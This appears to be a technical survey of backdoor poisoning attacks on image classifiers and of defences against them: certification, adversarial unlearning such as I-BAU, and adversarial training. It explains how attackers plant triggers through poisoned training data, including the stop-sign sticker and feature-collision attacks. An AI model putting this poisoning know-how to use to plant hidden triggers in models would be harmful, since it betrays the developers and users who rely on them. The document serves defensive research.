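# Removing Backdoors by Adversarial Robustness and Certifying Against Training-Time Poisoning

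## Backdoors, adversarial examples and what a guarantee states

Training-time poisoning means changing, adding or removing training examples to change what the trained model does. An attacker may use it to plant a backdoor, which makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model's other behaviour stays largely unchanged. One kind of defence makes the model robust to small adversarial changes in its inputs. This often removes the backdoor in tests but gives no guarantee against untested attacks. Another kind proves that a bounded amount of poisoning cannot change a given prediction, but it lowers accuracy, requires more computation or covers only a small amount of poisoning.

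Attackers can tamper with training because developers use data from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) lists several ways to do this. An attacker can leave corrupted files on the web for scrapers to collect, send bad examples directly to a system that learns from its users (such as a spam filter), or join a federated learning scheme, in which many devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server.

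### A stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier of US street signs that worked normally on ordinary photographs and classified a stop sign as a speed limit once it carried a special sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. To plant such a rule through the data, an attacker takes some photographs of stop signs, pastes the sticker into each, changes the label to "speed limit" (the target label) and mixes the results into the training set. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, write the resulting set as

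$$\mathcal{D}' = \big\{\underbrace{(x_1+\delta_1,\, \tilde y_1),\ \dots,\ (x_r+\delta_r,\, \tilde y_r)}_{\text{corrupted}},\ \underbrace{(x_{r+1},\, y_{r+1}),\ \dots,\ (x_n,\, y_n)}_{\text{untouched}}\big\}$$

The attacker corrupts $r$ of the $n$ training images, adding a pattern $\delta_i$ to each corrupted image $x_i$ and giving it the label $\tilde y_i$. The poisoning budget is the maximum number of images the attacker may corrupt.

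Training then adjusts the parameters to fit the whole set, including the doctored photographs. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) describes the outcome as "learning two classifiers in one". A model with spare capacity can hold both a normal classifier for ordinary inputs and the attacker's classifier for inputs with the trigger.

Two numbers describe how well the attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attacker wants it high because users will discard a model that performs poorly. In the street-sign experiment, it fell by less than 1%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns the target label. Manoj and Blum count only inputs whose true label differs from the target, which is sensible because labeling a speed-limit sign as a speed limit is not an error. They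 also require that the trigger not change the input's true label, so a Post-it note on a stop sign qualifies as a trigger.

In their analysis, when the model has features that ordinary data never uses, the number of poisoned examples that suffices for the attack does not depend on the number of clean examples. The attack can therefore keep working even as adding clean data shrinks the poisoned share towards zero. The theorem concerns an idealised learner that fits its training set exactly, but it is a good reason to state a poisoning budget as a count as well as a percentage.

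### Attacks without triggers, attacks without false labels

Many poisoning attacks use no trigger. The attacker corrupts the training data but never modifies a test input. Some of these attacks degrade a model's overall performance, while others target a few inputs chosen in advance. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes in which the attacker fills messages labelled as spam with words from legitimate email, so that the filter later gives legitimate email a high spam score.

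A separate distinction concerns the labels. The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack: the photograph shows a stop sign, the label is "speed limit", and a careful reviewer could catch the mismatch. In a clean-label attack the label looks right. One way to get there is a feature collision. The attacker picks a test image $x_t$ to have misclassified, takes a correctly labelled image $x_b$ from the class it should land in, and solves

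$$x_p = \arg\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2$$

where $f$ is a network that turns images into internal features. The left-hand term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space. The right-hand term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps it looking like $x_b$, so its label still seems correct. After training on enough such images the model tends to assign that whole region of feature space, target included, to the wrong class.

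This attack has clean labels and no trigger, but an attack can have either property without the other. Clean-label backdoors, for example, do use a trigger. A guarantee whose proof assumes correct labels does not hold against an attacker who flips them.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with a small, often imperceptible change that makes a model misclassify it. Such examples can exist even if no one tampered with the training data. Some changes, called universal perturbations, cause errors when added to many different images, as a backdoor trigger does.

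Gu and colleagues saw that backdoors resemble adversarial examples, but considered adversarial examples more like bugs in a model nobody has tampered with, whereas backdoors are put there on purpose. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat inputs with those properties differently. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) takes the middle position that robustness to small input changes covers the backdoors that work like universal perturbations, but not those triggered by an ordinary feature of the scene or a physical object in front of the camera.

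The usual way to make a model resist adversarial examples is adversarial training, which solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The model $f$ has parameters $\theta$, and the loss $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the label $y$. For each training example, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on these perturbed examples, and training alternates between the two steps.

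Solving the inner problem exactly for a neural network takes too much computation, so in practice a few gradient steps approximate the maximum. The model learns to resist the perturbations this search finds, but a better search may find more damaging ones. Weber and colleagues justify seeking proofs by citing a record of empirical defences that failed once attackers adapted to them.

### Four limits on the attacker

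A certificate is a proof that a given prediction cannot change under any attack within a stated threat model, and the threat model is an exact statement of what the attacker may change and by how much. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, specify it with four numbers:

- $m_p$, the number of training examples the attacker may corrupt;
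- $\varepsilon_f$, how far the features of each corrupted example (for an image, its pixels) may move;
- $\varepsilon_l$, how far each corrupted label may move, which for ordinary classes is 0 (labels stay honest) or 1 (any label will do);
- $\varepsilon_{te}$, how far the test input may move.

A prediction is certified if it is the same for every combination of training set and test input within all four limits. To cover the stop-sign attack, $m_p$ must be at least the number of doctored photographs, $\varepsilon_l$ must be 1 to allow the false labels, and $\varepsilon_f$ and $\varepsilon_{te}$ must each be large enough to allow a Post-it note.

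Setting some limits to zero or infinity gives narrower threat models. With $(m_p, 0, 1, 0)$ the attacker can only flip training labels. With $(m_p, \infty, 1, 0)$ the attacker can replace up to $m_p$ training examples with anything but cannot change the test input, so a proof under this threat model does not cover a trigger added to that input. Weber and colleagues limit the total perturbation instead, requiring $\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2^2} < R$. They set no separate limit on the number of images changed, so with $R = 1$ an attacker could change one image by almost 1 or a hundred images by almost 0.1 each.

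Whether a trigger falls within the guarantee depends on how distance is measured. Gu and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits, with a small "x" in the corner as the trigger. Suppose the x consists of five pixels that change from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its Euclidean length is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.2. Rose and Oprea set $\varepsilon_f$ and $\varepsilon_{te}$ to 1 in their backdoor experiments on digits, so on that pixel scale even this x falls outside the guarantee. Measured by the number of changed pixels, its size would be only 5. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* argues more generally that a certified defence built on one metric does not hold against attacks that use another.

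A guarantee also depends on which operations count as corruption. Rose and Oprea let the attacker replace examples but not insert or delete them. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, mostly count additions and removals, which is closer to what happens when someone uploads files for a scraper to find.

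### Two promises about one triggered photograph

"Certified against backdoors" can mean two different things. Let $h(x, \mathcal{D})$ be the prediction on input $x$ after training on dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Here $x$ is a photograph of a plain stop sign, $x+\Omega$ is the same photograph with the sticker, $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training set and $\mathcal{D}'$ is the poisoned one.

The *same-input promise* is that poisoning makes no difference to this very photograph, sticker and all:

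$$h(x+\Omega,\ \mathcal{D}') = h(x+\Omega,\ \mathcal{D})$$

The *joint promise* is that poisoning and sticker together make no difference:

$$h(x+\Omega,\ \mathcal{D}') = h(x,\ \mathcal{D})$$

Now suppose the sticker happens to fool an honest model as well. Perhaps the attacker chose a universal perturbation as the pattern. The predictions might then be:

| | Clean training data | Poisoned training data |
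|---|---|---|
| Plain stop sign | stop | stop |
| Stop sign with sticker | speed limit | speed limit |

The same-input promise compares the two cells of the bottom row. They agree, so the promise holds even though the car drives through the junction. The joint promise compares the bottom right cell with the top left, and it fails. The cleanly trained model lacks ordinary robustness to the adversarial example, which would require $h(x+\Omega, \mathcal{D}) = h(x, \mathcal{D})$. Together, this condition and the same-input promise imply the joint promise.

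The converse holds if the joint promise covers every attack within its limits. One such attack adds the sticker and leaves the training data unchanged. The prediction on the stickered sign must therefore equal $h(x, \mathcal{D})$ whether the training data is clean or poisoned, so poisoning the data doesn't change that prediction.

Weber and colleagues make the same-input promise, and they explain it as meaning that the attacker gains nothing from having embedded the pattern in the training set. Their comparison dataset is the poisoned one with every $\delta_i$ set to zero, which, read literally, removes the stickers but keeps the false labels $\tilde y_i$. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) also defines the certified input, in the backdoor case, as one that already carries the trigger. Saxena and colleagues object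 that several earlier certificates, including RAB, do not capture joint changes to training and test data. Their own definition is the joint promise, as is Rose and Oprea's. Someone who wants to know whether the car will stop needs the joint promise.

The defender never sees the clean dataset, but this is less of a problem for checking either promise under limits like Rose and Oprea's. If the poisoned data lie within these limits of the clean data, the clean data lie within the same limits of the poisoned data. A certificate computed from the data the defender holds therefore covers the clean data too.

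### Certified accuracy and measured attack success

Both promises guarantee only that a prediction stays the same, and that prediction may be wrong. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also carry a certificate at a stated budget. Under the joint promise, no attack within that budget can push accuracy below this figure. Testing an actual attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because the worst possible attack does at least as much damage as the one tested. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack.

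Certified accuracy and attack success rate are not directly comparable. For a two-class version of the digit task, Rose and Oprea report certified accuracy above 45% when the attacker may corrupt 2% of the training set. Their proof does not cover the remaining images, though an attacker may not be able to fool the model on those either. The proof relies on sampled models, and they allow a 0.001 probability that it is wrong. An attack success rate near zero means that the attacks tested rarely produced the target label. Another attack might still produce it, and the model can be wrong even when an attack fails, for example if it classifies a triggered stop sign as a yield sign instead of the target label.

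### Who can use which defence

Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a network design to an outside trainer and gets back trained parameters. The user can check the model's accuracy on held-out data, but a backdoored model passes this check. The trainer may have poisoned the data, altered the learning procedure or set the parameters by hand, so a bound on the number of corrupted examples does not limit what this attacker can do.

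Such a user can either reject the model or purify it, which means changing the trained model to remove the backdoor, usually with a small clean dataset. Ordinary retraining does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifier of US traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

Most certificates, by contrast, require the defender to control training. Rose and Oprea train 10,000 models on randomly altered versions of the digit data and 1,000 on altered versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The defender must have the training data and pay for the runs, but doesn't need a clean dataset or to know which examples are bad. A company that trains on scraped data can do this and also purify the result afterwards.

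There is a partial exception for the user with a finished model. Some methods add noise to the test input to certify a classifier against small changes to that input, without retraining it. *Blind Backdoors* points out that this robustness extends to any backdoor whose trigger is such a small change. It does not extend to the Post-it note, which is a physical object.

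## Removing a backdoor from a trained model by adversarial unlearning

A defender removing a backdoor from a trained model knows neither the trigger nor the target label, so adversarial unlearning uses a substitute for the trigger. The defender searches for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify a small set of clean examples, then fine-tunes the model to label them correctly even with the perturbation present. If the perturbation exploits the same learned rule as the trigger, the fine-tuning also weakens the backdoor.

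### Why a search can find a stand-in for the trigger

A trigger is an unusually effective universal perturbation, because the model has learned to respond to it almost regardless of what else the image shows. Searching a backdoored model for universal perturbations may find the trigger itself or another pattern that causes the same response.

In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) found evidence for this even with ordinary adversarial examples, computed separately for each image and not aimed at any particular class. A clean model with ten classes spread these examples about evenly over the wrong classes, but backdoored models assigned more than 40% of them to the attacker's target class.

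They also compared the model's internal features for adversarial examples and triggered images. For WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, the distance between the two was 48.13 when they computed the adversarial example on a clean model and 15.85 when they computed it on the backdoored one. For the simpler case of a linear classifier with an added patch as the trigger, they proved a lower bound on how much of the adversarial perturbation points in the patch's direction.

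Wang and colleagues had already used a stand-in for the trigger in 2019, in a method called Neural Cleanse. For each class, the defender reconstructs a pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class. The defender then decides which class the attacker targeted and fine-tunes the model on images that carry the reconstructed pattern and the correct label. This works poorly when the trigger isn't a single pattern. When Mu and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on WaNet and on an attack whose trigger changes from image to image, both attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

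### I-BAU: one perturbation for all the images

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combined the search and the fine-tuning in a single min-max problem. Their algorithm for solving it is I-BAU, short for implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning. With $n$ clean examples, the problem is

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C_\delta} H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

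The maximisation here is outside the average, so a single $\delta$ has to raise the average loss over all the images, much as a trigger would. In ordinary adversarial training it is inside the average, and every image gets its own perturbation. Because the defender doesn't know the attacker's target label, the search pushes predictions away from the correct labels instead of towards a target. The defender therefore doesn't have to go through the classes one by one or assume that the attacker targeted only a few of them. The only assumption is that the attacker adds a trigger no larger than $C_\delta$.

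The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding a universal perturbation with an existing algorithm and updating the model to resist it. Zeng and colleagues ran this procedure 20 times on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate varied widely between runs and fell slowly and erratically within a run.

They give two reasons. The existing algorithm computes a perturbation for each image and adds these together, and the individual perturbations can cancel out. Alternation also treats $\delta$ as fixed while it updates $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when $\delta$ is the exact maximiser, but in practice the search only approximates it. (Zeng and colleagues add that the theorem requires convexity, which neural networks lack.)

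I-BAU corrects for the unfinished search. Let $\delta(\theta)$ be the perturbation that the search actually returns for parameters $\theta$, and let $\psi(\theta)=H(\delta(\theta),\theta)$ be the resulting loss. A change in $\theta$ affects this loss directly, and also indirectly by changing the perturbation that the search returns. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\psi(\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta H}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{(\nabla\delta(\theta))^{\top}\,\nabla_\delta H}_{\text{indirect}}$$

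Plain alternation keeps only the direct term. This makes no difference at an exact maximum strictly inside the size limit, because $\nabla_\delta H=0$ there and the indirect term vanishes. If the search stops before reaching the maximum, $\nabla_\delta H$ is not zero, so alternation can omit a nonzero indirect term.

The remaining difficulty is $\nabla\delta(\theta)$, the rate at which the perturbation changes with the parameters. If the search had converged, $\nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)=0$ would hold for every $\theta$. Differentiating that equation and solving for $\nabla\delta(\theta)$ gives

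$$\nabla\delta(\theta)=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H$$

I-BAU uses this formula even though the search has not converged. A one-dimensional example shows why this can help. Let $H=\theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2$ and $\theta=2$. The true maximum is at $\delta=2$, and the gradient of the maximised loss with respect to $\theta$ is 2. If the search stops early, at $\delta=1$, the direct term is only 1. The indirect term is also 1, because $\nabla_\delta H=\theta-\delta=1$ and the formula gives $\nabla\delta=1$. The two terms add up to the correct gradient, 2.

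The correction is exact here only because $H$ is quadratic in $\delta$. For a neural network it is an approximation, which Zeng and colleagues justify by noting that second-order optimisation methods tolerate inaccurate second derivatives. The sum of the two terms, computed this way, is called the implicit hypergradient.

Each round of I-BAU has three steps:

1. Start from $\delta=0$ and search for a $\delta$ within the size limit that raises $H$.
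2. Approximate the indirect term with an iterative solver, such as the conjugate gradient method. This avoids building and inverting the matrix of second derivatives.
3. Add the direct term and update the model: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla\psi(\theta)$, where $\beta$ is the step size.

On the attack that had made plain alternation erratic, a single round suppressed the backdoor, and the attack success rate fell smoothly. But the two methods differ in both the search for the perturbation and the gradient, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the hypergradient.

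### How well I-BAU worked in its original tests

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on eleven attacks, including WaNet and two others whose triggers are not simply added to the image. They also proved that the algorithm converges when $H$ is convex. Because $H$ is not convex for a deep network, the evidence for I-BAU comes mainly from the tests.

They compared it with six other defences. Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and TABOR reconstruct triggers. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the model. Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes the model guided by a teacher model. The sixth, differentially private training, works on the poisoned data itself, so unlike the others it needs access to that data.

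In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 20% of the training set and the defender held 5,000 clean images. Before the defense, seven single-target attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, and clean accuracy was about 85%. After I-BAU, attack success was between 3.4% and 18.3%, and clean accuracy was between 82.3% and 84.1%. A model guessing at random would output the target class 10% of the time, so most of these backdoors had almost no effect left. The highest remaining success rate, 18.3%, was for a smooth, low-frequency trigger. Fine-pruning reduced that trigger's success rate to 9.4%.

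On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, attack success fell to 5.1% or less. Clean accuracy rose slightly because the fine-tuning gave the model more clean data.

The formulation does not depend on the number of target classes, which mattered most when the attacker mapped every class to the next one. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reduced this attack's success rate only from 85.0% to 82.9%. I-BAU reduced it to 10.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 86.4% to 80.3%. When the attacker used seven triggers with seven different targets, I-BAU cut average attack success from 98.4% to 13.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points. Neural Attention Distillation did about as well on this test, but severely reduced accuracy on the traffic signs.

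A further experiment gave the defender only 100 clean images. The attack planted a watermark trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Defence, with 100 clean images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 99.96% |
| I-BAU | 76.9% | 4.0% |
| DeepInspect | 69.5% | 1.1% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 36.1% | 5.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 73.0% | 97.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 84.1% | 99.9% |
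| TABOR | 83.5% | 99.7% |

With 2,500 clean images, I-BAU kept 82.2% clean accuracy and left attack success at 7.0%, so using less data lowered clean accuracy but did not stop I-BAU from removing the backdoor. The eight-point loss at 100 images is large but within the ten points that Zeng and colleagues treat as acceptable. They varied the amount of clean data only for this attack.

I-BAU was also fast, taking about 7 seconds on average to push attack success below 20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45 for fine-pruning and 385 for Neural Cleanse. On the traffic-sign dataset, which has more classes to go through, Neural Cleanse took 1,865 seconds and I-BAU took 8.

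### Separate perturbations for each image

In Progressive Backdoor Erasing, which Mu and colleagues based on their findings about adversarial examples, the defender computes a separate adversarial example for each clean image instead of a shared perturbation, then fine-tunes the model on these examples with their correct labels. The examples resemble triggered images, so this is similar to training on triggered images with many different labels, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target label. A second round of fine-tuning, on the unperturbed images, restores accuracy.

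When Mu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 in 2022, it reduced the success rates of five attacks to 1.4% or less, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. But they set the perturbation's parameters separately for each attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used can't do this, so they should probably expect worse results.

The method also has a version for a defender who has the poisoned training set but no clean data. The defender first purifies the model with a random sample of the training set, poison included. The backdoored and purified models should give similar outputs on clean images and different outputs on poisoned ones, so the defender ranks the training images by how similar the two outputs are. The defender then uses the images with the most similar outputs as the dataset for the next round.

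Against Blend, an attack that faintly mixes a second picture into the image, the average precision of this ranking rose from 0.25 to 0.93 over the rounds, where 1 is a perfect score. This version left attack success below 2% for four of the five attacks. The fifth, the BadNets attack of Gu and colleagues, still succeeded 11.3% of the time because it needs only a few poisoned images to plant a backdoor, and some get past the ranking.

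### Unlearning only the errors that two models share

Many adversarial examples have nothing to do with the backdoor, and training a model to resist all of them lowers its accuracy. In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) identified the ones related to the backdoor by comparing the original backdoored model with the model being repaired.

Suppose a triggered stop sign made the original model answer "speed limit", the target label, and still makes the repaired model give that answer. The image is then a *shared* adversarial example, meaning that both models assign it the same wrong class. A perturbed stop sign that fools only the repaired model, or makes one model answer "speed limit" and the other "yield", cannot be a triggered image on which the backdoor worked before and still works. For images on which the trigger originally worked, the defender can therefore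 ignore examples that are not shared.

This reasoning leads to a bound on the backdoor risk $\mathcal R_{bd}$, which is the attack success rate on the defender's clean images from outside the target class:

$$\mathcal R_{bd}\ \le\ \mathcal R_{sub}\ \le\ \mathcal R_{adv}$$

The adversarial risk $\mathcal R_{adv}$ is the share of the same images for which some allowed perturbation causes an error. $\mathcal R_{sub}$ is smaller because it includes only shared adversarial examples for images on which the trigger originally worked. For the other images, it includes all adversarial examples, so that the repair does not make previously resistant images vulnerable. Both inequalities require the trigger's change to be an allowed perturbation.

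The defender doesn't know on which images the trigger worked, so the algorithm treats it as having worked on all of them. It searches for a perturbation of each image that raises the loss of both models and keeps their output probabilities close together. If the original model then gives the perturbed image $\tilde x$ a wrong label $\tilde y$, the fine-tuning adds the penalty

$$-\log\big(1-p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x;\theta)\big)$$

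where $p_{\tilde y}$ is the probability that the repaired model assigns to that wrong label. A second term keeps the model accurate on clean images.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned, Shared Adversarial Unlearning reduced the success rate of the Blend attack from 99.9% to 6.1%, while I-BAU reduced it to 14.0%. Against an attack that adapts its trigger to each image, the success rate was 1.3% after Shared Adversarial Unlearning and 63.4% after I-BAU. This larger gap is consistent with the difference between the methods, because I-BAU searches for a single perturbation that works on every image.

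The penalty discourages the original model's wrong answer without requiring the right one. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the purified model gave the target label to only 0.06% of images with the Blend trigger, but the trigger still cut its accuracy from 50% on clean images to 25%.

Shared Adversarial Unlearning also failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, though it succeeded on CIFAR-10. Its search allowed changes of up to 0.2 in any pixel value. WaNet's largest change to a pixel averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 but 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, above that limit.

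### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (Wu and Wang, 2021) adversarially perturbs the model's weights instead of the images, on the idea that the neurons carrying the backdoor are unusually sensitive to such perturbations. The defender then prunes the neurons whose sensitivity passes a preset threshold.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) object in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* that the right threshold can depend on the dataset and the attack, and that the method performs worse when the clean dataset is very small. Choosing a threshold is hard for a defender who has no triggered images to check the result on.

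### Perturbing the latent representation

A search over pixels has to allow for every way an attacker might alter an image. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) instead searches in the latent representation, the vector that the network passes to its final, linear layer. A backdoor must affect this vector to change the prediction, whether the attacker adds a patch to the image or warps it.

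For each class $k$, they compute the shortest vector $s$ that moves every clean image into that class:

$$s_k^*=\arg\min_{s}\ \tfrac12\|s\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^{\top}(\hat x_i+s)\ \ge 0\ \ \text{for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the latent representation of image $i$, and $w_j$ contains the final layer's weights for class $j$. The constraints require class $k$ to score at least as high as every other class on every image. The result is again a universal perturbation. Because the final layer is linear, this problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the true minimum, which I-BAU's search over pixels is not guaranteed to do.

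Planting a backdoor brings the target class's decision boundary closer to the other classes, so $s_k^*$ should be unusually short for the target class. The defender scores each class by how many standard deviations its vector's length lies from the mean over all classes, and flags any class that scores below a threshold. For CIFAR-10 the threshold was −2.0. The target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92 in six attacks, and the lowest score in a clean model was −1.48. The defender then fine-tunes the model to classify the clean images correctly both with and without the target class's vector added to their representations.

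The main tests used one target class, and the flagging rule depends on the target class being an outlier. If three of ten classes had equally short vectors and the other seven had equally long ones, the three would lie about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule would flag none of them. Neural Cleanse has a similar weakness when an attacker targets many classes.

Iwahana and colleagues compared their method with eight others, though not with I-BAU. They poisoned 10% of the training data and gave the defender clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The averages over six attacks include the following:

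| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | GTSRB: clean accuracy | GTSRB: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.73% | 99.71% | 94.23% | 98.95% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 89.88% | 49.34% | 84.20% | 59.39% |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 89.96% | 1.14% | 92.85% | 0.09% |
| FT-SAM | 92.86% | 2.02% | 94.57% | 34.09% |
| Latent perturbation | 92.24% | 2.43% | 93.94% | 2.39% |

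FT-SAM fine-tunes the model with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that favours parameters whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It did well on CIFAR-10, but on the traffic signs BadNets' attack success remained at 100%, which is not apparent from FT-SAM's average on that dataset.

The latent method performed similarly on both datasets, although BadNets still had a 10.9% success rate on CIFAR-10. Shared Adversarial Unlearning removed more of the backdoors on average but lost more clean accuracy. Iwahana and colleagues also report a combined score that rewards a fall in attack success and penalises a fall in accuracy. By that score, their method came first on Tiny ImageNet, but FT-SAM beat it on CIFAR-10 and Shared Adversarial Unlearning beat it on the traffic signs.

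### The same defence in different tests

Scores for one method can vary widely between papers. Four papers tested Adversarial Neuron Pruning against the Blend attack on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. Before the defence, the attack success rate was above 99.9% in each.

| Test | Attack success after Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues, 2022 | 1.8% |
| Wei and colleagues, 2023 | 84.9% |
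| Karim and colleagues, 2024 | 5.8% |
| Iwahana and colleagues, 2025 | 91.1% |

I-BAU's results on Tiny ImageNet vary by a similar amount. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that BadNets still had a success rate of 98.3% after I-BAU, while Karim and colleagues measured 7.2% a year later. The two tests used different networks, and the attacker poisoned 10% of the data in the first and 5% in the second. The comparison can't show whether the gap came from the network, the poisoning rate or the settings chosen for I-BAU. Karim and colleagues also tested I-BAU on the much larger ImageNet, where it lowered attack success by an average of 90.5 points over eleven attacks and reduced clean accuracy by 6.0 points.

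All four papers proposed a method of their own, so the researchers didn't have much reason to find the best settings for Adversarial Neuron Pruning or I-BAU. But a defender would need the trigger to find those settings by experiment, so the poor results are a warning even if careful tuning could have avoided them.

### Where the clean data comes from

Purification experiments usually give the defender clean images from the same source as the training data. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested what happens with other kinds. They applied seven purification methods to models carrying seven different backdoors, and varied the clean dataset but not its size. It contained one of the following:

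- images that the model had seen in training, with all poisoned ones removed;
- images that they had reserved from the same source and kept out of training;
- the same kind of images with altered brightness;
- synthetic images from a generative model;
- for CIFAR-10, external images from ImageNet, shrunk to the right size.

Defenses that used images seen in training preserved clean accuracy best, but sometimes removed the backdoor less effectively. For example, ordinary fine-tuning worked poorly against the Blend attack with these images and better with unseen ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar data moves the parameters further from their backdoored values. This movement can also make the model forget what it had properly learned.

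With external images, the cost in accuracy was large. These are the clean accuracies for a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor:

| Defence | Reserved images | External images | External images after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 89.0% | 82.7% | 86.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.7% | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| FT-SAM | 90.2% | 79.7% | 87.0% |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 86.8% | 79.9% | 84.0% |

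Attack success was below 2% in all these cases, so a defender who checked only that number would miss the damage to accuracy. Synthetic images were less harmful here, and Shared Adversarial Unlearning kept more accuracy with them (88.5%) than with reserved images. Synthetic images did far worse on Tiny ImageNet, where FT-SAM used them to remove the BadNets backdoor but left the model with 15.4% clean accuracy.

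The last column of the table shows a remedy that Wei and colleagues call Guided Input Calibration. Before purification, the defender changes each clean image slightly to lower the backdoored model's loss on the correct label, the reverse of an adversarial perturbation. This brings the images closer to the model's training data. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised FT-SAM's clean accuracy from 15.4% to 39.6%, while attack success stayed below 0.1%. Calibration sometimes leaves slightly more of the backdoor in place, because it makes the images less unfamiliar to the model, and that unfamiliarity had helped remove the backdoor. The defender also still needs clean images that somewhat resemble the training data.

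## Adversarial training on the poisoned data

A defender who controls training can train the model adversarially on the poisoned data from the start, instead of repairing it afterwards as I-BAU does. This needs no clean images. Its success depends largely on whether the perturbations used in training can add and erase the trigger.

Suppose every input has two features. In ordinary data, the first is +1 or −1 and matches the label, and the second is 0. The attacker's trigger sets the second feature to 0.3, and the target label is +1, so each poisoned example is (−1, 0.3) with the label +1. The classifier $\text{sign}(x_1+5x_2)$ fits the whole training set. It classifies ordinary inputs by their first feature and gives the poisoned ones a score of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so it labels them +1.

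If adversarial training can perturb each feature by up to 0.3, its search for damaging perturbations can add the trigger to an ordinary input, turning (−1, 0) into (−1, 0.3), and the loss penalises the answer +1 at that point. The search can also erase the trigger from a poisoned example, which leaves (−1, 0) with the label +1. Ordinary examples at the same point have the label −1, so no classifier can get both right. If the ordinary examples outnumber the poisoned ones, a classifier makes the fewest errors by getting the poisoned ones wrong.

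### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum give a general condition for when a backdoor like this is possible. They consider two-class problems in which a true classifier $h^*$ labels every input correctly, and a learner that picks a classifier with the fewest training errors from some class $\mathcal H$. The *memorisation capacity* is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ disjoint, nonempty sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ with the following property. For every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

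$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of ordinary data. The capacity therefore counts how many extra sets of inputs the learner could label arbitrarily without making errors on ordinary data. In the example above, the triggered inputs form one such set. The classifier $\text{sign}(x_1+5x_2)$ labels them +1, $\text{sign}(x_1)$ labels them −1, and both are perfect on ordinary data.

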